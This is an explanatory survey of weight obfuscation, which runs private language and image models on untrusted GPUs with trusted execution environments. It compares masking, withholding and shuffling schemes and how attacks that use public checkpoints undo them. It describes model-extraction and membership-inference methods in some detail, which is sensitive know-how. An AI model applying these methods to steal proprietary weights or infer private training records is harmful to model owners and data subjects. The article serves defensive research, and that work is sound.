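# Obfuscating model weights on untrusted GPUs

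## What runs on the GPU and what its owner can see

Weight obfuscation is a way to run a private neural network on someone else's computer without giving them a usable copy. The model's owner disguises the weights, the arrays of numbers that training produced, and the other party's graphics processor (GPU) does the heavy arithmetic on the disguised version. A small protected area on the same machine stores the secrets used to disguise the weights and corrects each result. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such schemes from 2022 to 2025, including its own. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 have since broken most of the schemes that add little computation, and much of the research now tries to explain why weights that look like noise can still reveal the model.

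A model's owner can keep the weights secret by running the model on its own servers and selling access. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems on phones, gives reasons to run it on the user's device instead: the user's data stays there, answers come back faster, and the system works without a network connection. Some customers are businesses, such as a financial institution that runs a supplier's model on its own machines. In either case, the machine's owner can unpack the installation package, scan the memory while the model runs, or listen on the bus between processor and GPU. With the plain weights, they can use the model without paying or sell it on. They can also test whether a particular record was in the private training data more accurately than they could without them.

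### The TEE and its limits

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Arm TrustZone are the common kinds. The machine's owner can start the code inside a TEE and pass data in and out, but cannot read the TEE's contents.

In practice, side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing, memory access patterns and similar traces, sometimes work against TEEs. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) and most later papers set these attacks aside and assume the TEE is secure. Every security claim about weight obfuscation therefore depends on that assumption.

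Model weights need to be disguised on the GPU because the TEEs in ordinary machines can't run a whole language model at a useful speed. These TEEs sit on the CPU, which multiplies large matrices far more slowly than a GPU does. They also have little protected memory, often around 128 megabytes on edge devices, while a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma on phones, where caching the parameters in TEE memory makes inference fast but uses memory inefficiently.

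Estimates of the slowdown differ. Zhang and colleagues give a factor of up to about 50, citing Slalom, a 2018 system that first split this kind of work between a TEE and a GPU. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports 112 times the latency for inference wholly inside the TEE, against 1.49 times for its proposed scheme. The exact factor depends on the hardware and the model, but either slowdown is large enough that the arithmetic has to run outside the TEE. Some recent NVIDIA server GPUs have their own trusted environment, which changes the problem, but most hardware in use does not.

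### Dividing a transformer block

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, is a stack of blocks with the same layout. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations in a block by whether they use private weights and whether they account for most of the computation. The shares of computation in the table come from Wang and colleagues.

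| Operations | Share of computation | Private weight matrices | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers: query, key, value and output projections, feed-forward layers | about 66% | yes | GPU, with disguised weights |
| Attention products between tokens | about 25% | no | GPU |
| Normalisation, softmax, activation functions, residual additions | under 8% | no | TEE |

The linear layers multiply the data by matrices fixed during training. These layers hold nearly everything the owner wants to protect, but they also require the most computation in the block, which makes it hard to keep them off the GPU. The attention products multiply one set of intermediate results by another to work out how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on every other token. The computation they require grows with the square of the text's length. They contain no weights, although the intermediate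 results may still reveal something. The remaining operations require little enough computation to run in the TEE.

A deployment that keeps some operations or secrets in the TEE and runs the rest on an untrusted GPU is usually called a TEE-shielded partition. BERT-base, a small language model often used in this literature, has 12 blocks with six weight matrices each, so 72 matrices must be obfuscated.

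### One layer, step by step

The input $X$ to a linear layer is a matrix with one row per token and $n$ columns, where $n$ is the width of the model (768 for BERT-base). The victim model, which is the private model the owner wants to hide, has a weight matrix $W$ for this layer, assumed here to be $n$ by $n$ for simplicity. Each column of $W$ is a weight vector, and its inner product with a token's row of $X$ gives one number of that token's output. $W_{\text{pre}}$ is the corresponding matrix in the public checkpoint from which the owner fine-tuned the victim. The exposed weights $\widetilde{W}$ are the weights the GPU holds after $W$ is disguised.

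Before any input arrives, the TEE or the owner's server applies a secret transformation to $W$ and releases the result $\widetilde{W}$ into GPU memory. The keys of the transformation stay in the TEE. When there is an input to process, the TEE sends $X$ across, the GPU computes $X\widetilde{W}$ with its ordinary routines, and the product comes back. The TEE then applies a recovery step $\mathcal{R}$ which satisfies

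$$\mathcal{R}(X\widetilde{W}) = XW.$$

So the layer's output is what the original weights would have given, and the model loses no accuracy beyond rounding. The TEE then runs the normalisation or activation function, and the result becomes the next layer's input. A model that generates text runs through all its layers again for each new token.

The true output $XW$ has to stay in the TEE, because anyone who saw both $X$ and $XW$ for $n$ linearly independent tokens could solve a linear system for $W$, however the weights were disguised. Many designs also mask $X$ before it leaves the TEE, a technique that goes back to Slalom.

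### Why a random mask costs too much

The obvious disguise is to add random numbers. The TEE draws a matrix $R$ of the same size as $W$, releases $\widetilde{W} = W + R$, and subtracts $XR$ from whatever the GPU returns:

$$X\widetilde{W} - XR = X(W+R) - XR = XW.$$

A two-by-two case shows the mechanics. Let the input be $(1, 2)$ and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ 1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -1 \\ 1 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

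The GPU returns $(10, 21)$. The TEE computes $XR = (7, 12)$ and subtracts it to get $XW = (3, 9)$. If the entries of $R$ are large and independent, the GPU's owner can learn almost nothing about $W$ from $\widetilde{W}$.

Computing $XR$, however, took the TEE four multiplications, as many as $XW$ would have taken. The two counts are equal at every size. At width 768, each product takes $768^2 = 589{,}824$ multiplications per token, so the TEE could have computed $XW$ itself with no extra multiplications. Zhou and colleagues, who set out this argument, call the construction self-defeating. The mask is also as large as the weights. The TEE could save storage by regenerating the mask from a short random seed, but it would still have to do the multiplications. *MirageNet* (2026) treats the amount of data the TEE must store as a key design problem alongside computation.

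A usable scheme therefore needs a structured mask. Suppose $R = AB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ each have 768 rows and only two columns. $R$ still has 589,824 entries, generally all nonzero, but the TEE never has to write them out. It multiplies the token's row by $A$, which takes $768 \times 2 = 1{,}536$ multiplications and gives two numbers, then multiplies those by $B^{\top}$, which takes another 1,536. The total is 3,072 multiplications per token, 192 times fewer than for the dense mask. $R$ has rank 2, and a mask of this kind is called a low-rank mask.

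The saving shrinks as the rank $r$ increases. For a square matrix, the TEE needs $2nr$ multiplications per token, which reaches $n^2$ at $r = n/2$, or 384 at this width. The break-even rank is different for BERT-base's feed-forward matrices, which are four times as long on one side as on the other. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, counted the operations for all 72 matrices and found that removing a rank-$r$ mask takes $r/512$ of the arithmetic of running them all in the TEE. That fraction is 0.20% at rank 1, and the saving disappears at rank 512. These are operation counts, and measured times would also depend on the TEE and on the traffic to and from the GPU.

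Zhou and colleagues turn these requirements into a definition. A valid scheme must recover $XW$ exactly; disguising and recovering must together take the TEE far less computation than $XW$ itself would; and an adversary with a fixed budget of observations and labelled data must fail to build a good copy of the model. The second condition rules out most of the methods that would make the third easy to meet. All 768 columns of the rank-2 mask above lie in a single plane of a 768-dimensional space. This lets the TEE remove the mask with little computation, but it is also a regularity that the GPU's owner can look for. The other operations that need little computation leave regularities too. The TEE can undo a secret rescaling of the columns with one division per output number, and a secret reordering with no arithmetic at all, but neither changes the direction of any weight vector.

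### What the adversary has

Most papers assume roughly the same adversary, the owner or user of the device, who follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as possible from it. Cryptographers call such an adversary "honest but curious". The adversary can read all GPU memory and every array that passes between the TEE and the GPU, but cannot see inside the TEE. If the TEE changes its keys from time to time, the adversary can keep each version of the disguised weights and compare them.

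An adversary who cheated, for example by returning wrong products to see what happens, would be stronger. Wang and colleagues leave that problem to Freivalds' algorithm, an existing randomised check that lets the TEE verify a matrix product with much less computation than multiplying the matrices itself. The assumption that the adversary only observes is more important for defences than for attacks, because an adversary who cheats can still use any attack that works for an observer, but may also break defences that hold against observers.

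The adversary can also collect labelled examples by querying the deployed model. Studies usually limit these to 1% of the original training set, which is just under 4,000 examples for MNLI, a benchmark with 393,000 sentence pairs that several of them use. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that makes no queries.

The adversary's most valuable resource is the public checkpoint from which the owner's model was built, which is free to download. Training a language model from scratch costs so much that owners normally fine-tune a public checkpoint on private data, and known fingerprinting techniques let an outsider identify which one they used. Some earlier defences had looked good because they were tested against an adversary who made no use of public models. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary a public model, and those defences failed. Most later work has also assumed that the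 adversary uses public models. This assumption doesn't cover models trained from scratch, against which most attacks in the literature would have no starting point.

### Why the public checkpoint gives so much away

Fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Wang and colleagues measured the change using three models and four datasets. For each weight vector of the victim model, they computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to the public vector it started from, to the second-closest public vector, and to random public vectors.

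| Compared with | Average cosine distance | Angle that this corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| The public vector it started from | 0.0006 | about 2° |
| The second-closest public vector | 0.7999 | about 78° |
| A random public vector | 0.9951 | nearly 90° |

In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two vectors only two degrees apart are unlikely to be that close by chance. If a vector in GPU memory has kept its direction, an adversary can match it to the public vector it came from by comparing their directions, even if the TEE has shuffled the order and changed all the lengths.

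Fine-tuned weights are likely to stay close to the public checkpoint because the owner chose that model for its general abilities, and training that moved the weights far would destroy those abilities. In practice, fine-tuning is short and uses low learning rates. Wang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned BERT-base and GPT-2 for three epochs (passes through the data) at learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00003. They also cite earlier work in which the whole change from fine-tuning fits into a matrix with as little as 0.5% of the original's rank. To remove the similarity, a defender would have to deliberately move the weights away from the checkpoint and keep the model working.

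The victim model is worth stealing even though its weights are close to the public checkpoint's. The small difference $W - W_{\text{pre}}$ contains everything the owner added by fine-tuning, and a shift of two degrees in every weight vector of every layer is enough to turn a general model into a good classifier. The checkpoint doesn't contain this difference, but the exposed weights do, in obfuscated form. The adversary can use the checkpoint as a reference to undo the obfuscation, because it shows where each exposed column belongs and roughly how long it should be. Restoring the columns also recovers the private difference.

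### What counts as a theft

The adversary's copy is called the surrogate model, and researchers judge it against two baselines. The white-box baseline is what an adversary achieves with the victim's plain weights. The black-box baseline is what the same adversary achieves without using the exposed weights, typically by fine-tuning the public checkpoint on the small labelled set. At best, a TEE-shielded partition limits the adversary to the black-box level, because an adversary could train an imitation from queries even if the model never left the owner's server.

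Zhou and colleagues measured both baselines on ten combinations of model and task. Some of them, with the accuracy that blind guessing would give, are:

| Model and task | Guessing | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 1% | 68.44% | 90.44% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI (sentence pairs, 3 classes) | 33% | 45.80% | 84.67% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 50% | 58.20% | 93.16% |
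| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 33% | 72.36% | 91.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 50% | 69.53% | 96.68% |
| Average of all ten | | 62.51% | 91.11% |

Papers often report an attack's accuracy as a ratio to the black-box baseline, but these ratios aren't comparable across papers. The white-box adversary scores 1.46 times the black-box accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 1.70 times in Wang and colleagues', and more than four times in Zhang and colleagues' older experiments on image-recognition networks. The ratios differ partly because the papers use different tasks. On a two-class task like SST-2, guessing already gets half the answers right, so the ratio can hardly exceed 2. A surrogate at 1.4 times the black-box accuracy would mean a nearly complete theft in the first study and a fairly good defence in the third. It is safer to measure how much of the gap between the black-box and white-box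 baselines an attack closes.

For classification, Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the victim's. Liu and colleagues also report agreement (called fidelity in other papers), the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and victim give the same answer. Agreement is the stricter measure, because two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can still disagree on up to 20% of them if they get different inputs wrong. High agreement shows that the adversary has copied this particular model, including its mistakes, rather than trained another of similar accuracy.

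Neither measure tests whether the recovered weights equal the original ones. A thief who wants to use or sell the model needs one that behaves like the original, and a neural network tolerates small errors in its weights. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples can help correct the errors that remain. For example, if the adversary knows the direction of every weight vector but only roughly its length, a short round of fine-tuning can adjust the lengths. A defence that leaves some uncertainty in every weight may therefore protect very little.

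A test can also overstate the protection that obfuscation provides if the adversary loads the exposed weights into a surrogate unchanged and fine-tunes from there. Zhou and colleagues tried this against six configurations, and average accuracy was between 39.6% and 41.1%. An adversary who ignores the exposed weights does much better, at 62.5%, because disguised weights are a poor starting point for training. According to Wang and colleagues, papers proposing obfuscation schemes commonly used this test to show that the schemes worked. But when Zhou and colleagues first undid the disguise, with the same exposed weights and labelled data, average accuracy rose to about 90% against each of the six configurations.

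## Keeping selected weights in the TEE and leaving the rest readable

A model's owner can store and run the weights they judge sensitive in the TEE and leave the rest undisguised on the GPU or the ordinary part of the processor. If the sensitive part is small, the TEE does little computation. However, the protection depends on a guess about where in the network the private information is, and an adversary with the public checkpoint can often fill in the missing part.

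### Withholding whole layers

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) splits image classifiers by depth. The first layers run in ordinary memory and pass their output to an Arm processor's TEE, which runs the last layers and returns the answer. Early layers learn general features such as colours, while late layers learn what is specific to the training task. Earlier research had also found that the last layer reveals the most about individual training records.

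Mo and colleagues wanted to protect those records. They tested membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in the training set, but did not test whether an adversary could copy the model. They measured the attack's precision, which is the share of images it labels as training images that really were. Guessing gives 50%. On AlexNet, an older image network, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, precision fell from 84.7% to 51.1% when the TEE ran only the last layer. Running the first layers in the TEE instead made no significant difference.

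Running the last layer in the TEE added about 3% to CPU time. When the TEE held as many layers as fit in its 16 megabytes of protected memory, a single inference took up to ten times as much CPU time. Mo and colleagues attribute much of this increase to starting the TEE program and allocating its memory, which a device would have to do only once.

Protecting the last layer adds little overhead because the layer is small, but its size also makes it easy for an adversary to replace. In ResNet18, a common image network with about 11 million weights, the last layer for 100 classes has $512 \times 100 = 51{,}200$ weights, under 0.5% of the total. The adversary can read the layer's input in ordinary memory and gets a label back for each query, which is enough to train a new last layer with far fewer examples than a whole network would need.

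If the TEE also returns exact confidence scores for all classes, one of the output settings that Mo and colleagues tried, the adversary doesn't need to train anything. Let $h$ be the 512 numbers that enter the last layer, $w_a$ and $\beta_a$ the weights and bias for class $a$, and $p_a$ its confidence score. For any two classes,

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (\beta_a - \beta_b).$$

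The right-hand side is linear in the unknown weights, so 513 queries with suitably different inputs give enough equations to solve for them. The equations determine the weights only up to a shift common to all classes, which has no effect on the answers.

### Withholding scattered weights

Other designs select individual weights from every layer. A 2022 scheme that Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude uses the TEE to hold the activation functions and the weights with the largest absolute values. The recommended setting keeps 1% of the weights there.

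*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) alters a few hundred weights so that the copy in ordinary memory stops working, and the TEE holds what it needs to correct the errors. For a ResNet-18 trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, altering 275 of the 11 million weights lowered accuracy from 93.07% to 10%, the same as guessing. Altering 275 randomly selected weights lowered it only to 91.35%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning to find the most important filters (groups of weights that each produce one output channel), and an optimiser then picks the new values that do the most damage.

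NNSplitter also saves protected memory by altering only weights whose true values are almost the same. For the ResNet-18 above, every altered weight was originally within 0.00008 of $c = -0.0012$. The TEE therefore stores only $c$ and the positions of the 300 altered weights, which is 301 numbers instead of 600. In nine combinations of network and dataset, the restored accuracy was at most 0.01 percentage points below the original.

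Both schemes amount to adding a sparse mask, a matrix $S$ in which nearly all entries are zero:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + S, \qquad XW = X\widetilde{W} - XS.$$

In Magnitude, $S_{ij} = -W_{ij}$ at the withheld positions, so the GPU effectively holds zeros there. In NNSplitter, $S_{ij}$ is the altered value minus $c$. To recover the output, the TEE multiplies each nonzero $S_{ij}$ by the $i$-th number of the input and subtracts the result from the $j$-th number of the output. This takes one multiplication per nonzero entry for each token. If 1% of a 768-by-768 matrix is nonzero, the TEE needs about 5,900 multiplications per token, compared with 589,824 for the full product and 3,072 for removing a rank-2 mask.

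Measured times are less favourable than these counts suggest. In the 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, the TEE took 7.4 milliseconds to remove a sparse mask, about 30 times as long as the GPU took to compute the matrix product. Removing a low-rank mask took 5.9 milliseconds at rank 2 and 9.5 at rank 4.

### Why a sparse mask hides so little

A weight vector with only a few altered entries still points in nearly the same direction. Suppose the withheld entries of a vector $w$ account for a share $p$ of its squared length, and zeros take their place. The cosine between the exposed vector and the original is then

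$$\cos\theta = \frac{w \cdot \widetilde{w}}{\|w\|\,\|\widetilde{w}\|} = \frac{(1-p)\,\|w\|^2}{\|w\|\cdot\sqrt{1-p}\,\|w\|} = \sqrt{1-p}.$$

If the weights follow a bell curve centered at zero, the 1% with the largest absolute values hold about 8.5% of the weight vector's squared length. Setting that 1% to zero gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.957, which is an angle of about 17°.

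In NNSplitter, the true values of the altered entries are close to zero, so the corresponding column $s$ of the mask is nearly perpendicular to $w$, and $\tan\theta \approx \|s\|/\|w\|$. Changing eight entries of a 768-entry vector to four times the typical size of a weight gives a ratio of $\sqrt{8 \times 16 / 768} \approx 0.41$ and turns the vector by 22°. This is much less than the roughly 78° between a fine-tuned vector and the second-closest public one, so an adversary could still match the exposed vector to its source.

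The owner could rotate the vector further by altering more entries, but a 60° rotation would take 144 entries of that size. That is 19% of the vector, so the TEE would have to do 19% of the original arithmetic. The altered entries would also be easy to spot, because only about one weight in 16,000 is that large in a normal distribution.

An adversary who has the public checkpoint can find even inconspicuous changes. The 2° turn from fine-tuning changes each entry by an average of around 3.5% of a typical weight. The adversary subtracts the checkpoint from the exposed weights and replaces the entries that differ by much more than this with their public values. The repaired matrix lacks the owner's fine-tuning only at the altered positions. With Magnitude, the adversary doesn't need to search, because the gaps are visible.

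NNSplitter's tests did not include this adversary. The scheme keeps altered weights within 95% of the original range so that they don't stand out among the other exposed weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried two attacks on it. Clipping the largest weights never raised accuracy to 50%. Fine-tuning the altered model on 10% of the training data raised a VGG-11 image network to 48.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.39% for the original. Both attacks start from the altered weights and don't use a public checkpoint, so the results apply mainly to networks trained from scratch. Collapse, a 2026 attack on combinations of lightweight disguises, also covers sparse masks.

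### Testing the designs against public models

The main test of this family is a study by Zhang and colleagues, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They reviewed 15 designs from 2018 to 2023, set aside five that didn't fit their threat model, and sorted the rest into five groups by what the TEE protects. They then attacked DarkneTZ, Magnitude, Serdab, SOTER and ShadowNet, one from each group. Serdab keeps the first four layers in the TEE. SOTER keeps a random 20% of the layers there and multiplies each of the others by a secret number. ShadowNet disguises the weights instead of withholding them, and the attack on it did about as well as one on an unprotected model.

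The attacks targeted AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 networks, each fine-tuned on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of object) and UTKFace (photographs of faces). Two other networks gave similar results.

The adversary works out the victim's architecture from the exposed part and downloads a public model with that architecture. They copy the exposed weights into it, leaving the public values in the positions that the TEE withholds. They then query the victim with a set of images less than 1% the size of the training data and train the patched model on the returned labels to produce a surrogate. For membership inference, the adversary uses the surrogate because it gives confidence scores, while the victim returns only labels. A second classifier uses these scores to predict whether an image was in the victim's training set.

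The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of network and dataset.

| What the TEE keeps | Surrogate accuracy | Share of the black-box to white-box gap closed | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 84.2% | 100% | 69.6% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.8% | 91% | 67.0% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 78.3% | 90% | 63.9% |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 76.0% | 86% | 62.3% |
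| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 73.1% | 82% | 58.0% |
| Everything (black-box) | 24.3% | 0% | 50.0% |

All four designs let the adversary close more than four-fifths of the gap. SOTER did best on both measures, but it put the most layers in the TEE. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study with more experiments, reports surrogates with 3.85 to 4.56 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 4.57 times for an unprotected model.

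DarkneTZ also failed to prevent membership inference, the attack it was designed to defend against. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, membership inference was right 81.1% of the time with the last layer withheld and 82.8% with nothing withheld. In 2020, Mo and colleagues had found results close to guessing on the same dataset. The two studies used different measures, but their attacks differed more. Mo and colleagues' adversary studied only the layers that remained visible, while Zhang and colleagues' adversary first rebuilt the missing layer and then studied the complete network.

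### No single best split

An obvious response is to put more of the model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest protected share of each design, measured in arithmetic operations, that brought the attack down to the black-box level.

| Rule for choosing what to protect | Share needed to stop model theft: average (range) | Share needed to stop membership inference: average (range) |
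|---|---|---|
| Last layers first | 82% (37–100%) | 17% (3–24%) |
| First layers first | 95% (39–100%) | 68% (39–91%) |
| Largest weights first | 91% (61–100%) | 56% (35–77%) |
| Random layers | 95% (61–100%) | 42% (0.1–73%) |

Preventing theft usually required keeping nearly the whole model in the TEE, which removes most of the reason for using a GPU. Protecting the last layers, as DarkneTZ does, looks sensible against membership inference, although one layer is too few.

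The share of the arithmetic that must run in the TEE also varies widely, which is as much of a problem as its average size. When the TEE protected AlexNet from the last layer backwards, 39% of the arithmetic was enough for STL-10 and UTKFace, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 needed all of it. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern for predicting the right share for a new model. The owner would have to run the attacks at many settings for every model and dataset, and would then know only that those attacks had failed.

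Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to owners dividing the model after training it on private data. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so by the time owners choose which weights to protect, every part of the model may contain private information.

### Dividing the model before training it

TEESlice, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, separates the private weights from the public ones before training rather than after. The owner starts with a public model, called the backbone, and never changes its weights. All the private training goes into small additional layers, called slices, which run in the TEE. The GPU holds only the backbone's weights, which anyone can download.

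Building such a model takes four steps:

1. The owner adds slices between nearby layers of the backbone. Each slice takes the output of one layer, transforms it and passes the result to a later layer. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
2. The owner trains the slices on the private data. Each slice also has a trainable number, its importance, which multiplies the slice's output. The training penalises complexity as well as errors, which pushes the importance of unhelpful slices towards zero.
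3. The owner removes all slices with an importance below 0.05 and then prunes in rounds. If accuracy is still above 99% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, the round removes the least important remaining slices. Every round ends with more training, whether or not it removed anything.
4. The slices that are left go into the TEE together with the backbone's activation functions, and the backbone's linear layers go to the GPU.

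The TEE also has to mask the data it sends to the GPU, even though the weights there are public. The data passing between the backbone's layers includes the slices' inputs and outputs, which would reveal the slices' weights if left unmasked. TEESlice adds fresh random numbers to each input and subtracts their effect from the GPU's result. The owner or the TEE computes this effect in advance.

Zhang and colleagues attacked TEESlice in the same way as the other designs. The adversary knew the backbone and the layout of the slices, which the scheme doesn't hide (some other designs obscure the layout with redundant branches). Membership inference did no better than guessing. The surrogates averaged 29.1% accuracy, slightly above the black-box average of 24.3%, and in one case reached 30.9% against 14.6%. These differences don't necessarily come from a leak, because the two adversaries' surrogates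 had different architectures and a black-box adversary can use any public model. When both adversaries had the same range of architectures and between 50 and 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference.

On average, the TEE did 5% of the model's arithmetic. The next table shows the effect for CIFAR-100 on a desktop computer with an Intel SGX processor and an NVIDIA GTX 1080 GPU.

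| Original network | Images per second: all in TEE | TEESlice | Unprotected GPU | Accuracy: original | TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 47.4 | 495.3 | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 288.6 | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 58.7 | 103.1 | 73.0% | 73.1% |

TEESlice was 18 times faster than running everything in the TEE, on average over all the datasets, but in these cases it was still up to ten times slower than the unprotected GPU. The GPU took less than 3% of the running time. The slices took 40%, moving data in and out of the TEE took 36%, and the activation functions took 21%.

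Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy overall. The average relative loss was 0.34% when they left out AlexNet, but ResNet18 lost three percentage points on CIFAR-100. AlexNet gained accuracy because every TEESlice model in the table has a ResNet18 backbone, which is a better network. Having slices throughout the network also seems to matter for accuracy. An earlier design, eNNclave, put a private last layer on top of public ones, and its accuracy fell by 34% on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

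TEESlice replaces an existing model with a new one that does the same job, rather than protecting the original. The owner needs the private data, control over the training and a public backbone good enough that small additions can adapt it to the task. A company that has bought a finished model, or fine-tuned one in the ordinary way, has to train a replacement from a public backbone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this training took about as long as the original fine-tuning.

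Language models may suit this approach well, because many owners already fine-tune them by a similar method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the public weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to them. A layer's output is then

$$XW = XW_{\text{pre}} + XAB^{\top}.$$

The GPU can compute the first term with public weights, and the TEE can compute the second. At width 768 and rank 8, the TEE's term takes 12,288 multiplications per token, 2% of what the full product takes. Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to language models with LoRA and report the same protection as keeping the whole model in the TEE. The earlier study tested BART, a smaller language model, on three text tasks. In those tests, surrogates averaged 55.5%, compared with 56.1% for the black-box baseline and 81.5% for the white-box baseline.

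Attacks that recover disguised weights do not apply to TEESlice, because the weights it exposes were already public. Its security depends on the TEE and on the masks that protect the traffic.

### Choosing critical tensors in a finished model

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, return to models that the owner has already trained. They argue that earlier designs failed because they chose what to protect by depth, size or chance, and that a better rule can find a small set of weights worth protecting. The rule works on tensors, which here means the separate arrays of weights within a layer. It gives tensor $k$, with $n$ weights $w_i^k$, the score

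$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i^k}\,\Delta w_i^k\right) \times \Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(f(M_{\text{vic}}^k),\, f(M_{\text{pub}}^k)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The first factor estimates how much the tensor's latest training updates $\Delta w_i^k$ reduced the error $L$. Dividing by $n$ stops large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size. The second factor compares the victim $M_{\text{vic}}$ with the public model $M_{\text{pub}}$. The function $f$ is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influence the network's decision. If the heat maps for a tensor are nearly the same in both models, the score is close to zero, because the adversary can get the same ability from the public model.

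The owner protects the highest-scoring tensors and simulates a theft to check whether this is enough. Training a surrogate to the end for every possible cut-off would take too long, so Sun and colleagues compare how quickly its error falls in the first epochs with how quickly it falls for a surrogate trained against a fully protected model. They aim to keep the surrogate's accuracy at most one percentage point above the black-box level. A separate test finds the intermediate results that differ most between training images and other images, and TensorShield masks only these.

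Sun and colleagues tested four image networks on four datasets, using a phone-class development board and a Raspberry Pi. On average, attackers' surrogate models were 1.03 times as accurate as those built with only black-box access, and membership inference did no better than against a fully protected model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, protecting about 8% of the weights was enough. Protecting the four deepest layers, as DarkneTZ might, covered more than 85% of the weights and was still not enough. On the board, this network took 0.12 seconds per image, while Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the TEE, took 0.30 seconds. The average speed-up over Occlumency was 4.3 times.

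The 8% is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that most of a model needs protection. A better selection rule may explain much of the difference, since a tensor's depth and size indicate little about what it learned from the private data. An attacker also had less accuracy to steal from Sun and colleagues' ResNet18, which scored only 60.7% on CIFAR-100, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 79.9%.

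A more serious doubt is that Sun and colleagues assume the adversary knows the full protection strategy, but test an attack that doesn't use that knowledge. The attack, which is the standard one from Zhang and colleagues' study, copies the exposed weights, fills the gaps from a public model and retrains everything. The owner also simulates this attack to decide how many tensors to protect, so the evaluation mostly confirms that the selection met its target.

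An adversary who used the rule would know that the exposed tensors are correct and that the withheld ones changed most in function during fine-tuning. The adversary could then freeze the exposed tensors and use the few labelled examples to train only the missing 8%. This is a natural attack to try, and the reported results don't rule it out, but whether it would work is an open question.

TensorShield also doesn't always keep the critical tensors inside the TEE. When a tensor requires a lot of computation, the system may send it to the GPU in obfuscated form, because that is faster. The protection of those tensors then depends on how hard the obfuscation is to reverse.

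## Scaling and reordering weight vectors

An owner can keep private weights from being read by disguising all of them. The two methods that need the least computation are multiplying each weight vector by a secret number and shuffling the vectors into a secret order. Seven of the nine schemes that Wang and colleagues list rely mainly on one or both. A model loaded from the disguised weights does no better than guessing, but an adversary with the public checkpoint can undo both changes within hours.

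### Two operations and their cost

To scale a matrix, the TEE draws a secret nonzero number for each column and places these numbers on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix $D$. The GPU receives $\widetilde{W} = WD$, in which column $j$ is $d_j$ times the original. Every number in the GPU's output is off by the factor of its column, and the TEE divides by that factor:

$$(X\widetilde{W})D^{-1} = XWDD^{-1} = XW.$$

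To shuffle a matrix, the TEE draws a permutation matrix $\Pi$, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. The GPU receives $\widetilde{W} = W\Pi$, which has the same columns as $W$ in a different order. The GPU's output contains the right numbers in the wrong places, and the TEE moves them back:

$$(X\widetilde{W})\Pi^{-1} = XW\Pi\Pi^{-1} = XW.$$

A scheme can use both. Take the input $(1, 2)$ and a weight matrix with columns $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 4)$, for which the correct output is $(3, 9)$. The TEE multiplies the first column by 7 and the second by 2, then swaps them:

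$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde{W} = WD\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 21 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The GPU returns $(18, 21)$. The TEE swaps the two numbers to get $(21, 18)$, divides by 7 and 2, and has $(3, 9)$.

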